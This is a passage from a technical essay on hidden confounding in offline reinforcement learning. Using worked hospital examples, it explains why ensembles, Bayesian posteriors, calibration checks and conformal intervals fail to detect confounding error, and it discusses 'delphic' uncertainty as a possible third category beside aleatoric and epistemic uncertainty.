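Missing information alone does not cause confounding. Suppose severity is still unrecorded, but the doctors in the first hospital ignore it and toss a coin. Out of 100 patients, 25 mild and 25 severe cases then get A, and on average 27.5 of them recover, a rate of 0.55. The rate for B is 0.65. Both rates are correct, and severity now only adds to the aleatoric uncertainty. Pace and colleagues note that a process with an incompletely observed state becomes confounded only if the behaviour policy had access to some of the missing information.

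Acting on hidden information also causes no confounding error if the information has no bearing on the outcome, as Bruns-Smith shows. Doctors who gave A to patients in even-numbered beds would cause no error as long as the bed made no difference to recovery.

Most offline methods assume that there is no hidden confounder. This means that, given the recorded history, the doctor's choice carries no further information about how the patient would fare under each possible course of treatment. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) call this assumption "no unmeasured confounder" in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* and show that, when it holds, the recorded frequencies of rewards and next states equal the true ones. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) use the older name *sequential ignorability* in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*,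 and consider the assumption almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown.

Over a sequence of decisions, missing information can cause error even without confounding. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) construct a process of H steps with a hidden state that persists over time. Neither the behaviour policy nor the new policy uses the hidden state, and the new policy never makes an action more than twice as likely as the behaviour policy does. The new policy's true value grows in proportion to H, but the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation grows only logarithmically in H, even with infinite data. The method fails because it relies on the Markov assumption, which is false here.

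So an error that survives unlimited data need not come from confounding. Confounding error differs from other such errors in that no other method could get the right answer from the same records. Bruns-Smith notes that importance sampling, which does not need the Markov assumption, remains valid when the behaviour policy ignores the hidden state. The treatment example has no such alternative.

### Would a longer history help?

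The course of a patient's illness can reveal a factor that the chart omits. Someone who gets worse for three days despite treatment is probably a severe case, and a learner that sees all three days can take this into account. How much the history helps depends on how the hidden factor changes over time. If it is drawn independently at each step, as with an accident in the middle of treatment, the past contains no information about its present value. Bruns-Smith argues that hidden factors in medicine are almost always persistent, such as poverty or an undiagnosed chronic illness, so the past contains more information about them.

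Kausik and colleagues prove that history can sometimes remove the error entirely. Their method groups trajectories by how the patients' states evolve, evaluates the new policy within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size. It recovers the policy's true value if the hidden factor stays fixed throughout and has a limited number of possible values. Those values must also lead to measurably different transitions in some situation that is common under all of them, and the new policy must only lead to states that appear in the data. In a sepsis simulator with the patients' diabetes hidden and trajectories of 60 steps, the method worked much better than ignoring the confounder.

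This does not contradict the proof above, because the assumptions rule out the rival worlds, but those assumptions are demanding. Each trajectory has to be long enough for the process to settle into a steady pattern that does not depend on where it started, and adding more short trajectories does not make up for a lack of long ones. Patients in intensive care get better or die, so their records hardly fit that description.

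A history also contains past actions, which can mislead a learner. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in records of the expert's choices, every opened box contains the prize. If a learner picks a box at random and uses these records to predict the result, it will put its chance of winning at 100% when the real chance is 50%, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

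The same problem arises in the treatment example if doctors make a second decision the next day. A patient has an 80% chance of being a mild case if the doctors gave them A yesterday, but a 50% chance if the learner gave them A without knowing the severity. A policy trained on the doctors' histories would apply the 80% figure to its own patients.

Ortega and colleagues describe this mistake as unrelated to confounding in observational data. The difference seems to be that a learner with the full causal model can avoid the mistake by updating on past observations while treating its own past actions as interventions. A learner with only the hospital's records has no such model. Pace and colleagues cite this work when they call policies that use history "equally prone" to confounding error. That claim is too strong in general, because the grouping method succeeds under its assumptions, but access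 to history does not guarantee that a policy avoids the error.

Li and colleagues tested this with the video game Pong. A skilled program played with a full view of the screen, while the learners saw recordings with the opponent masked. The program tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the recordings than they are. Neither a standard deep Q-network nor a version with memory of earlier frames learned to play well from the recordings. But a third learner, which played the masked game itself and so had no confounded data, also failed. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the failure was due to confounding and how much to not seeing the opponent.

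### How errors grow over many decisions

Kausik and colleagues also describe two worlds with repeated decisions. In medical terms, a hidden condition is either favourable or unfavourable each day, independently of other days, and a drug produces a good day only when the condition is favourable.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the condition is favourable | 0.6 | 0.4 |
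| Doctors give the drug on favourable days with probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Doctors give the drug on unfavourable days with probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of all days with the drug and a good outcome | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Share of all days with the drug and a bad outcome | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The drug seems to work half the time in both worlds, and the outcomes on days without it can match as well. If a patient took it every day for ten days, the expected number of good days would be 6 in the first world and 4 in the second, or 60 and 40 over a hundred days. By the argument above, any estimate is off by at least 1 good day in ten, or 10 in a hundred, in one of the worlds. In general, if the chance of a favourable condition is 0.5 + ε in one world and 0.5 − ε in the other, the unavoidable error over H steps is εH. With ε = 0.49, the expected numbers of good days over ten days are 9.9 and 0.1, so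 without some limit on the confounding, the data can rule out almost none of the possible values.

The error of a particular method may grow faster than this. Suppose the hidden factor takes a fresh value at each step and can change the doctors' odds of choosing an action by at most a factor of 1 + ε. Kausik and colleagues show that, for small ε, the error of fitted Q-evaluation is then at most of order εH². The bound contains H² because the estimated probability of the next state can be slightly wrong at every step, and each such error affects the rewards of all the remaining steps. In many problems, the method's error will be well below this bound.

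A persistent factor can be worse for importance sampling. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a single hidden factor decides whether the patient recovers, and the treatments have no effect. Suppose half the patients will recover, and doctors choose treatment A at each decision with probability 0.6 for these patients and 0.4 for the others. Among patients who have only received A, 60% recover if there has been one decision. The odds of recovery in this group rise by a factor of 1.5 with each further decision, so after ten decisions the share is 98%. Reweighting the records would give a value of 0.98 for always choosing A and 0.02 for never choosing it, when both are really 0.5.

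The confounder does leave a trace in these records, where ten As in a row occur about three times as often as they would if doctors tossed a fair coin each time. However, doctors who tended to continue whatever treatment they had started could produce exactly the same runs. If repeated doses of A also cured patients, the recoveries would match too, and always choosing A would be the right policy.

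## Why do ensembles and posterior variance miss confounding error?

The models in an ensemble all learn to predict the same quantity, which is the outcome among patients whose doctors chose to give them the treatment. They therefore don't disagree more where doctors acted on something unrecorded, so a cautious learner can't use their disagreement to avoid treatments whose value it can't work out from the records.

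### Every model approaches the same wrong number

Take an ensemble that estimates the recovery rate for treatment A in the treatment example. If the hospital gave A to everyone, 55% would recover, but 70% of the patients who got it from the doctors did. Training adjusts each model to reduce its average error on the records. For a model that predicts a recovery rate of v, the expected squared error on patients who got A is

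$$0.21 + (v - 0.70)^2,$$

where 0.21 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.7. The error is smallest at v = 0.70. A model that happened to start at the correct value, 0.55, would have an error of 0.2325, and training would move it away from the truth. Logarithmic loss has its minimum in the same place.

Different starting weights, resampled records and dropout change how a model gets to 0.70, and how far from it a limited sample leaves the model, but they all lead to the same number. Suppose M models predict v₁ to v_M, their average is v̄, and the true value is v. Their average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

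$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(v_m - v)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(v_m-\bar v)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{(\bar v - v)^2}_{\text{shared error}}$$

The epistemic estimate is only the first term. As records accumulate, that term goes to zero and the second goes to (0.70 − 0.55)² = 0.0225, so the models converge to the same prediction, which is wrong by 0.15.

Posterior variance behaves the same way. A Bayesian who considers all recovery rates equally likely, and then sees 7,000 of 10,000 patients recover on A, has a posterior with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.0046. The true value is more than 32 standard deviations away. Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic, which correctly describes the recovery rate among patients whom the doctors select for A. The mistake is to use it for a policy of giving A to everyone. (A Bayesian model that treated severity as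 a further unknown could keep some of its uncertainty, but the standard methods have no such variable.)

Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, make this argument for Bayesian neural networks. They plot several estimates of a treatment's effect drawn from the posterior. The estimates differ where there are no training data. Where there are plenty, they agree with each other but are still some distance from the true effect.

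Ensembles and posterior variance also miss confounding error in sequences of decisions. Disagreement between models about later states can carry back to their estimates for earlier ones, but not if the data are enough to make the models agree about the later states. The confounding error in the later estimates still carries back, because every model has it.

A more general argument drops the assumption that the models have converged. The second hospital, where doctors toss coins and A cures 70% of patients, produces records with the same distribution as the first hospital's. We calculate disagreement from the records, so it also has the same distribution in both hospitals. However the models are trained, they are just as likely to disagree in the second hospital, where 0.70 is correct, as in the first, where it is wrong by 0.15.

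### What happens to the interval as data accumulate

When 70% of n patients recover on A, the usual 95% interval for the recovery rate is 0.70 ± 1.96√(0.21/n). The share who recover varies from sample to sample, and so does the interval. The last column below gives the probability that the interval contains the true value, 0.55.

| Patients given A | Interval if exactly 70% recover | Probability of containing 0.55 |
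|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.691 to 0.709 | practically zero |

With ten patients, the interval often contains the truth, but only because having so few patients makes it wide. It would be just as wide without confounding. At about 36 patients, the lower end of the interval rises above 0.55, and after that, more records only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

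This also affects the choice of treatment. A's advantage over B is 0.20 in the records, but its true advantage is −0.10. With ten patients on each treatment, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.22 to 0.62, so a careful learner would not choose either treatment yet. With a hundred on each, the interval is 0.07 to 0.33, and the learner would confidently choose A, although B would save ten more patients in every hundred.

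### The hidden severity counts as noise

Severity strongly affects recovery, so it must leave some mark on the records. It does, but the mark is in the aleatoric estimate. If the hospital gave A to everyone, the variance of the outcome would be 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, which the law of total variance splits by severity:

$$0.2475 = \underbrace{0.5\,(0.16 + 0.21)}_{\text{within each group: } 0.185} + \underbrace{0.25^2}_{\text{between groups: } 0.0625}$$

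The first part is the randomness that remains when severity is known. The second comes from the difference in recovery rates, which are 0.8 in mild cases and 0.3 in severe ones. A learner without data on severity treats the whole variance of 0.2475 as randomness.

Jesson and colleagues note that hidden confounding shows up as unexplained variance, both in outcomes and in who gets treated, but that without further assumptions it is generally impossible to tell which part of the variance is due to confounding. Unusually high noise is therefore not a reliable warning. The treatment example shows why. If the doctors ignored severity, it would contribute the full 0.0625 to the variance in their records, and there would be no confounding error. With the doctors' actual choices, the recorded variance for A is 0.21, of which severity accounts for 0.04. The variance is also 0.21 in the coin-tossing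 hospital, where severity accounts for none of it.

Confounding can either lower or raise the noise. Compared with the variance if the hospital imposed each treatment, confounding lowers the variance for A from 0.2475 to 0.21 and raises it for B from 0.2275 to 0.25.

More detailed outcomes can provide better clues about hidden confounders. Jesson and colleagues point out that these confounders can give an outcome's distribution several peaks, and they use a model that can represent them. Two peaks in patients' recovery times would suggest that there are two kinds of patient, but would not show whether doctors had treated them differently, and the confounding error depends on that difference in treatment.

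### Models can agree about something none of them knows

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that an ensemble's disagreement can vanish while large uncertainty remains. The proof uses two regions of inputs, only one of which appears in the data. For example, suppose every recorded patient is an adult, half of all adults recover, and we want to predict whether a child will recover. Either 90% or 10% of children recover, and the two possibilities are equally likely. No number of adult records would help decide between them, but a few records of children would.

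The correct epistemic uncertainty about the child, measured as mutual information, is 0.368 nats. An ensemble that faithfully sampled the posterior would give this value, because half its models would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9.

Young's collapse theorem explains why trained networks can agree even when the outcome is uncertain. It applies to networks trained on many simulated problems, each consisting of some adult records and the outcome for one child. Children do well in half of the problems and badly in the other half, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.5. If this best prediction is unique, the networks can represent it, and training finds it, then every network predicts 0.5 and any reasonable measure of disagreement falls to zero. The uncertainty about the child is still 0.368.

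Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. The early figure was closer to the correct value only by coincidence, since it reflected the networks' random starting weights.

Disagreement can also be too large, which happens in the opposite regime, where many different settings fit the data perfectly. Young works this out for a linear model with more parameters than records. Training changes only the combinations of parameters that affect the fit and leaves the others at their random starting values. If those values have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for a new input x is

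$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where P_N x is the part of x about which the records contain no information. For a Bayesian whose prior on the parameters has standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖P_N x‖². The ensemble's estimate is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)². Starting weights a tenth as spread out as the prior would give 1% of the correct variance. In simulations with 60 parameters and 20 records, the variance of 256-member ensembles matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. So disagreement depended on a training setting that the programmer picks, often for unrelated reasons.

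Young's construction is about inputs that nobody sampled, and the paper does not discuss hidden confounding. Applying it to confounding is an inference, though a fairly safe one for the collapse. Both treatments are common in the treatment example, and the records determine a unique best prediction for each, so trained models will converge on it. In Young's case, the shared prediction of 0.5 is a sensible hedge and only the uncertainty estimate is wrong, but with confounding the prediction is wrong too. The second result applies less well to confounding, because starting weights have little influence where there are plenty of records.

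Ensemble disagreement is still useful under hidden confounding because it can reveal gaps in coverage. Jesson and colleagues trained an ensemble on IHDP, a standard benchmark with simulated outcomes, after hiding one variable that influenced the outcomes. Withholding the recommendations with the most disagreement moderately reduced the error rate of the rest. Withholding the most uncertain recommendations reduced it further when the measure of uncertainty also allowed for a hidden confounder.

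### A poor fit and a perfect fit to the wrong quantity

Ensembles also miss errors unrelated to confounding. The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025, revised 2026) shows that bias inflates the aleatoric estimate and lowers the epistemic one. Bias here means a systematic gap between the average trained model and the process that generated the data. It can arise because the models are too simple, or because regularisation, the usual protection against fitting noise, smooths away real patterns.

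In the earlier drug example, the effect on blood pressure varies between patients with a variance of 100. If every network in an ensemble underestimates the average response by 6 mmHg, the average squared error is 100 + 6² = 136. A network that learns the noise from its own errors will estimate the noise variance as 136. Because the networks all make the same error, their predictions hardly differ, and the epistemic estimate stays low.

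Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the effect with simulated data in which one region has almost no noise but a rapidly oscillating pattern. A deep ensemble failed to fit the pattern there. Its aleatoric estimate for the region was much too high, and its epistemic estimate was low even though the ensemble had the most to learn there.

Their second criticism is that a deep ensemble captures only part of the variance. All its members train on the same records, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not how much the results would change with a different sample of patients. To measure both sources of variance, the team trained networks on 20 separate datasets, with 10 random starts each. The total variance was larger than a ten-member ensemble's estimate. Bootstrap ensembles, which do vary the records, also underestimated it.

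*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more positive about ensembles. It agrees that they capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from the randomness of training, but finds that this appears to be the larger part. The disagreement matters for rare combinations of illnesses, where data are scarce, but not for confounding, because in both accounts the variance is around an estimate of the recorded outcome.

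Like confounding error, the bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe is shared by every model and so causes no disagreement. But their bias is a poor fit to the data, whereas confounding error remains even when the fit is perfect. In the treatment example, a model too simple to take account of the treatment would predict the overall recovery rate, 0.60, for everyone. Among patients who got A this is too low by 0.10, which a comparison with the records would reveal. A more flexible model would predict 0.70 for them and match the records exactly, but this better fit would raise the error for a policy of always giving A from 0.05 to 0.15.

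The newest evidence on shared errors comes from language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a model's avoidable loss into a visible part, which appears as disagreement among models, and an invisible part, which remains after their predictions are combined. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. According to the paper's fitted curves for the Qwen family, a model ten times larger has about 24% less disagreement and 47% less invisible error. Ensembles would therefore capture a growing share of epistemic uncertainty as models grow, though how fast that share grows depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

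This helps with poor fit but not with confounding, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure error against the true distribution of the next piece of text in the kind of data they recorded. The equivalent for the hospital is the recorded recovery rate, so a model that predicts 0.70 for A has no error by that standard.

### Why the usual checks pass

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, using either held-out data or help from domain experts. Held-out data are records that developers set aside before training to test how well a model predicts new cases. They work well for exposing a poor fit.

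When the data are confounded, choosing a model by its error on held-out records favours the wrong one. If the hospital sets aside a fifth of its records, about 70% of the held-out patients on A will have recovered and 50% of those on B, just as the confounded model predicts. That model's average squared error is 0.23, while a model that gave the true interventional values, 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B, would have an error of 0.2525.

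A *calibrated* model gives probabilities that match observed frequencies, so 70% of the patients it gives a 70% chance of recovery do recover. The confounded model is also calibrated when checked against the hospital's records, because the check includes only patients to whom the doctors gave A. If the hospital then gave A to everyone, only 55% would recover and the model would no longer be calibrated, but this would be discovered only after patients had received the worse treatment.

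In a reply to Jiménez and colleagues, Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a stricter test called *epistemic calibration*, which checks the disagreement between models as well as their average. It groups together cases for which the ensemble gives the same set of predictions φ. Within each group, the variance of the predictions should equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency f:

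$$\operatorname{Var}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\varphi)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is always larger than the left by (f − φ̄)², where φ̄ is the average prediction. The test therefore requires the average prediction to be correct in every group, whether or not the models agree. Hoarau proves that when an ensemble passes, disagreement adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction. For example, two groups of patients with the same average prediction recover at the same rate, even if the models agree about one group and disagree about the other.

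Hoarau regards this as complementary to the criticism. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no method gives a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty, while Hoarau argues that a particular model can still be trusted if it passes the test. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, dropout and a related method did fairly well, and random forests did worst among the methods for which Hoarau designed the test. The test is a reasonable defence against poor fit, because a large shared error within a group would create a gap between the two sides of the equation.

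Confounding error leaves no such gap. Once an ensemble has converged in the treatment example, every model predicts 0.70 for A, which matches the 70% recovery rate among recorded patients on A, so both sides of the equation are zero. If the hospital imposed A, the right-hand side would become (0.55 − 0.70)² = 0.0225 and the equation would no longer hold, but no one can calculate that figure from the existing records.

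Testing a model at other hospitals is a stronger check, and developers of medical models often rely on it. It can still miss confounding if doctors elsewhere respond to the same unrecorded signs. A second hospital with the same patients and habits would again have recovery rates of 70% and 50%. If its doctors paid less attention to severity, giving A to 60% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones, only 60% of patients on A would recover. That mismatch would be a useful warning of confounding, though a different mix of patients could also cause it. The vasopressin rule's results at 227 other hospitals therefore make a chance finding less likely, but do much less to rule out confounding.

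Accurate predictions can lead to harmful decisions even without a hidden confounder. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to offer palliative radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, and they die sooner. The model then separates long from short survivors even better than before, so a test of its accuracy would look like a success.

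The paper concludes that good performance on historical data, including in external validation, does not guarantee that a policy based on the model will help patients. *From algorithms to action* (2022) adds that such a model could meet every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models. In both papers, the problem is that the model describes outcomes under the old treatment policy. Hidden confounding makes this harder to fix, because estimating the treatment's effect from the recorded data can still give the wrong answer.

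### Why conformal intervals pass too

*Conformal prediction* seems more promising because its guarantee holds for any model. The basic method sets aside some records, measures how far the model's predictions for them are from the outcomes, and makes its intervals wide enough to cover the desired share of those errors. With m records set aside and a target of 90%, a new outcome falls inside its interval with a probability of at least 90% and, if no errors are tied, at most 90% plus 1/(m + 1).

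The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. A patient treated under a new policy comes from a different source. Suppose every mild case given A goes home within ten days and every severe case stays longer. Mild cases make up 80% of the recorded patients on A, so ten days is a valid 80% upper limit on the length of stay for new patients whom the doctors choose for A. If the hospital gives A to everyone, only half of the patients will be mild, so only half will go home within ten days.

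Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, extend the method to predicting what would happen under a given treatment. They give more weight to records of patients who were unlikely to get it, so that the weighted records resemble the whole population. This works under *strong ignorability*, which includes the assumption that there is no hidden confounder. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that randomised experiments satisfy this assumption automatically, but in observational studies it is untestable and hard to justify. The assumption is still common in newer work, such as *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025).

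Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding*, show what goes wrong without it. For a patient in state s who got treatment a and had outcome y, the correct weight is

$$\frac{P(y \mid s, do(a))}{P(y \mid s, a)} \times \frac{P(s)}{P(s \mid a)}.$$

The first fraction compares how common the outcome is when someone imposes the treatment with how common it is in the records. It equals 1 if there is no hidden confounder, and the rest then depends only on how often patients in state s get the treatment, which the records show. A hidden confounder can make the fraction differ from 1, and the records alone do not determine its value.

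In the treatment example, the weight should be 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 for patients who recovered on A and 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 for those who did not. Calculating these weights requires knowing 0.55, the value the learner is trying to find. Chen and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish the hospital's records from a smaller set of cases with randomly assigned treatment. The coverage of their intervals can then fall short of the target by at most the average error in the estimated weights.

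## Is confounding error a third kind of uncertainty?

Standard estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both miss confounding error, which is a reason to give it its own category. Pace and colleagues do this with *delphic uncertainty*, the variance of a policy's value across worlds compatible with the data. This uncertainty could also count as epistemic, because knowing how severe each patient's illness was would remove it. Some engineers and statisticians hold that the categories depend on the model, in which case the question has no single answer. Part of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish the error from uncertainty about the error.

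### An error and uncertainty about it

In the treatment example, the recorded recovery rate for A, 0.70, is too high by 0.15. That error is a fixed number, even though nobody at the hospital knows it. At the coin-tossing hospital, which has the same records, the error is zero. Uncertainty about the error depends on what a person knows, so someone who has only the records should be equally uncertain about it at both hospitals.

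Error and uncertainty can each occur without the other. A converged ensemble at the first hospital has an error of 0.15 but no uncertainty about it. A careful analyst at the coin-tossing hospital may doubt the figure of 0.70 even though it is correct.

Alamri and colleagues similarly split a model's expected loss into bias, epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty. They note that the last two can be computed from the model alone, while computing the bias requires the true distribution. With squared error, a converged ensemble's bias term for A is 0.15² = 0.0225 if the true distribution is the one that would result from imposing A, and zero if it is the one in the records. So confounding error is a bias and not a kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty about its size still has to be classified.

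### A third term in the variance

The law of total variance, which splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, also produces the delphic term if we apply it twice. Let w be a compatible world, θ the parameters of a value model within that world, and Q the value. Within one world, the law gives the familiar two parts. Pace and colleagues then place a probability distribution over the worlds and apply the law again. The total variance is the average variance within a world plus the variance between the worlds' means:

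$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid\theta,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}\Big]+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{w}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}.$$

Suppose a learner has unlimited records and gives equal weight to the severity world, where A cures 55%, and the coin-toss world, where it cures 70%. For the next patient who gets A under a new policy, the aleatoric part is the average of the outcome variances in the two worlds, 0.2475 and 0.21, which is 0.22875. The epistemic part is zero. The two cure rates each lie 0.075 from their mean, so the delphic part is 0.075² = 0.005625. The three parts add up to 0.234375, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.625.

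The delphic part is only 2.4% of the total, but it affects every patient in the same direction. If the hospital gives A to 1,000 patients, chance gives the number of recoveries a standard deviation of about 15. Uncertainty about which world is real contributes a standard deviation of 75, because the expected number is either 550 or 700. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other in this way, and that an analyst who misclassifies it may overlook the dependence.

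Pace and colleagues explain their formula with three limiting cases:

- With unlimited data and no confounding, the parameters and the world converge to the truth, and only aleatoric uncertainty remains.
- If values are deterministic and only one world is compatible with the data, the only uncertainty is epistemic and comes from having too few records.
- With unlimited data and deterministic values, only delphic uncertainty remains.

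To illustrate the last case, suppose everyone who got A recovered and nobody who got B did. Perhaps A cures everyone and B cures no one. Or perhaps neither treatment does anything, and the doctors gave A to the half of patients who were going to recover anyway. The value of A is 1 in one world and 0.5 in the other, so with equal weights the delphic variance is 0.0625. (In the second of these worlds, an individual's outcome still looks random to anyone who cannot tell which patients will recover. The aleatoric term is zero only for the average over hidden contexts, which is how Pace and colleagues define Q.)

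The coin-tossing hospital has no confounding, but the severity world still fits its records perfectly. The set of compatible worlds depends only on the observational distribution, which the two hospitals share, so they have the same delphic uncertainty if the worlds are given the same weights. More data would narrow the set to one world only if the analyst already had grounds for ruling out the others.

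Nor does the formula show that delphic uncertainty is separate from epistemic uncertainty. If we treat the world as one more unknown alongside θ, the ordinary two-part split has an epistemic term of

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\theta,w}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w]\big)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w])\big]+\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big),$$

which is the sum of Pace and colleagues' epistemic and delphic terms. They have divided the epistemic uncertainty of a larger model into two parts. The division is still useful, because different kinds of data reduce the two parts.

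### More data or different data

Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in two ways: as mutual information, and as whatever uncertainty disappears as training data accumulate. Young proves that these definitions are inconsistent, using a version of the example with adult records and a child patient. In this version, either all children recover or none do, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

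The mutual information is then 0.693 nats, and the aleatoric term is zero because anyone who knew which possibility was true could predict the outcome exactly. But no number of adult records reduces the uncertainty, so by the other definition it is not epistemic and would have to be aleatoric, which means no classification satisfies both definitions.

An obvious defence is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young replies that this gives up the definition as stated, since whether uncertainty is reducible now depends on which data we are allowed to collect. The paper accordingly replaces the two categories with three:

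- *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true hypothesis.
- *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source.
- *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears only if the data come from somewhere else.

The source of the records can matter a great deal. If the child's chance of recovery is either 0.1 or 0.9, adult records leave the uncertainty at 0.368 nats. Records of k children reduce it to at most 0.6ᵏ nats, which is below 0.0061 for ten children. Adding more records of the uninformative kind can even increase the uncertainty. In another of Young's constructions, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 records to 0.0145 with 32, because the extra records made the rival hypotheses' predictions for the new case easier to tell apart but gave no evidence about which hypothesis was right.

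Young's examples concern patients missing from the data, but the categories also fit confounding, where the source that has to change is how patients are given treatments. With equal weights on the severity and coin-toss worlds, the mutual information between the world and the next outcome under A stays at 0.012 nats however many records the hospital adds. If the hospital instead gave A to 100 randomly chosen patients, the variance between worlds would fall from 0.005625 to about 0.001 on average.

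The table lists what unlimited data of each kind would remove, assuming that severity is the only possible confounder.

| Source of uncertainty about A | Usual label | More of the same records | Records that include severity | Randomly assigned treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, once severity is known | Aleatoric | No | No | No |
| Differences in severity between patients | Aleatoric | No | Yes | No |
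| Too few records | Epistemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not knowing which world is real | Delphic | No | Yes | Yes |

The answers cannot be predicted from the usual labels. Recording severity removes some of the uncertainty labelled aleatoric, and an experiment removes the delphic part without changing the differences between patients. Young makes a similar, practical criticism: a single epistemic number does not show whether a system needs more data or different data. Many programs that choose which data to collect request more samples wherever that number is high, which would be wasted effort at our hospital.

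### The categories depend on the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Kirchhof and colleagues describe this as a school of thought in which the terms are labels practitioners use to tell each other which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, use a dice roll to illustrate how the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. All the uncertainty about a fair roll is aleatoric if nothing more is measured, but exact measurements of the die's position and motion would make the result predictable and leave no aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same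 argument about a coin toss and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model.

Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the recorded variables x, Var(Y | x), and all other uncertainty as epistemic. By this definition, severity contributes to aleatoric uncertainty until someone records it. Among patients who got A, the recovery rate is 0.80 for mild cases and 0.30 for severe cases, compared with a recorded average of 0.70. These differences from the average account for 0.04 of the recorded variance of 0.21.

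The same two gaps also produce the confounding error. Their average is zero for the patients whom the doctors chose for A, but not for the equal mixture of patients who would get A under the new policy:

$$0.8(0.1)+0.2(-0.4)=0,\qquad 0.5(0.1)+0.5(-0.4)=-0.15.$$

Calling severity aleatoric accounts for the noise it adds to the records but not for the error it causes when the policy changes. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen are right that a modeller's choices affect the labels, but if the hospital gives everyone A, 55 in 100 patients recover whatever the modeller chooses.

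*Ontological* uncertainty is another candidate for a third category. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term for uncertainty about whether an analysis uses adequate variables, categories and models. The paper argues that no analysis can detect this uncertainty from within its own framework, and that formal treatment is impossible because it would only create another framework. A hospital where nobody has thought of severity is in this position. But once somebody suspects a hidden factor, we can compare compatible worlds and calculate how much they differ. This comparison is itself a larger framework, as the paper's argument implies, and it may leave out something else.

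### A Bayesian who includes the confounder

A Bayesian can put the confounder in the model, which is a good objection to Pace and colleagues' claim that epistemic methods cannot capture confounding error. If a Bayesian starts with even odds on the severity world and the coin-toss world, the odds never change, because every dataset is equally probable in both. The posterior for the value of A has mean 0.625 and variance 0.005625, however many records there are. This variance is the right size, since the estimate is off by 0.075 in both worlds and 0.075 squared is 0.005625. A standard posterior converges to 0.70 with zero variance, although its squared error is 0.0225 if the severity world is real.

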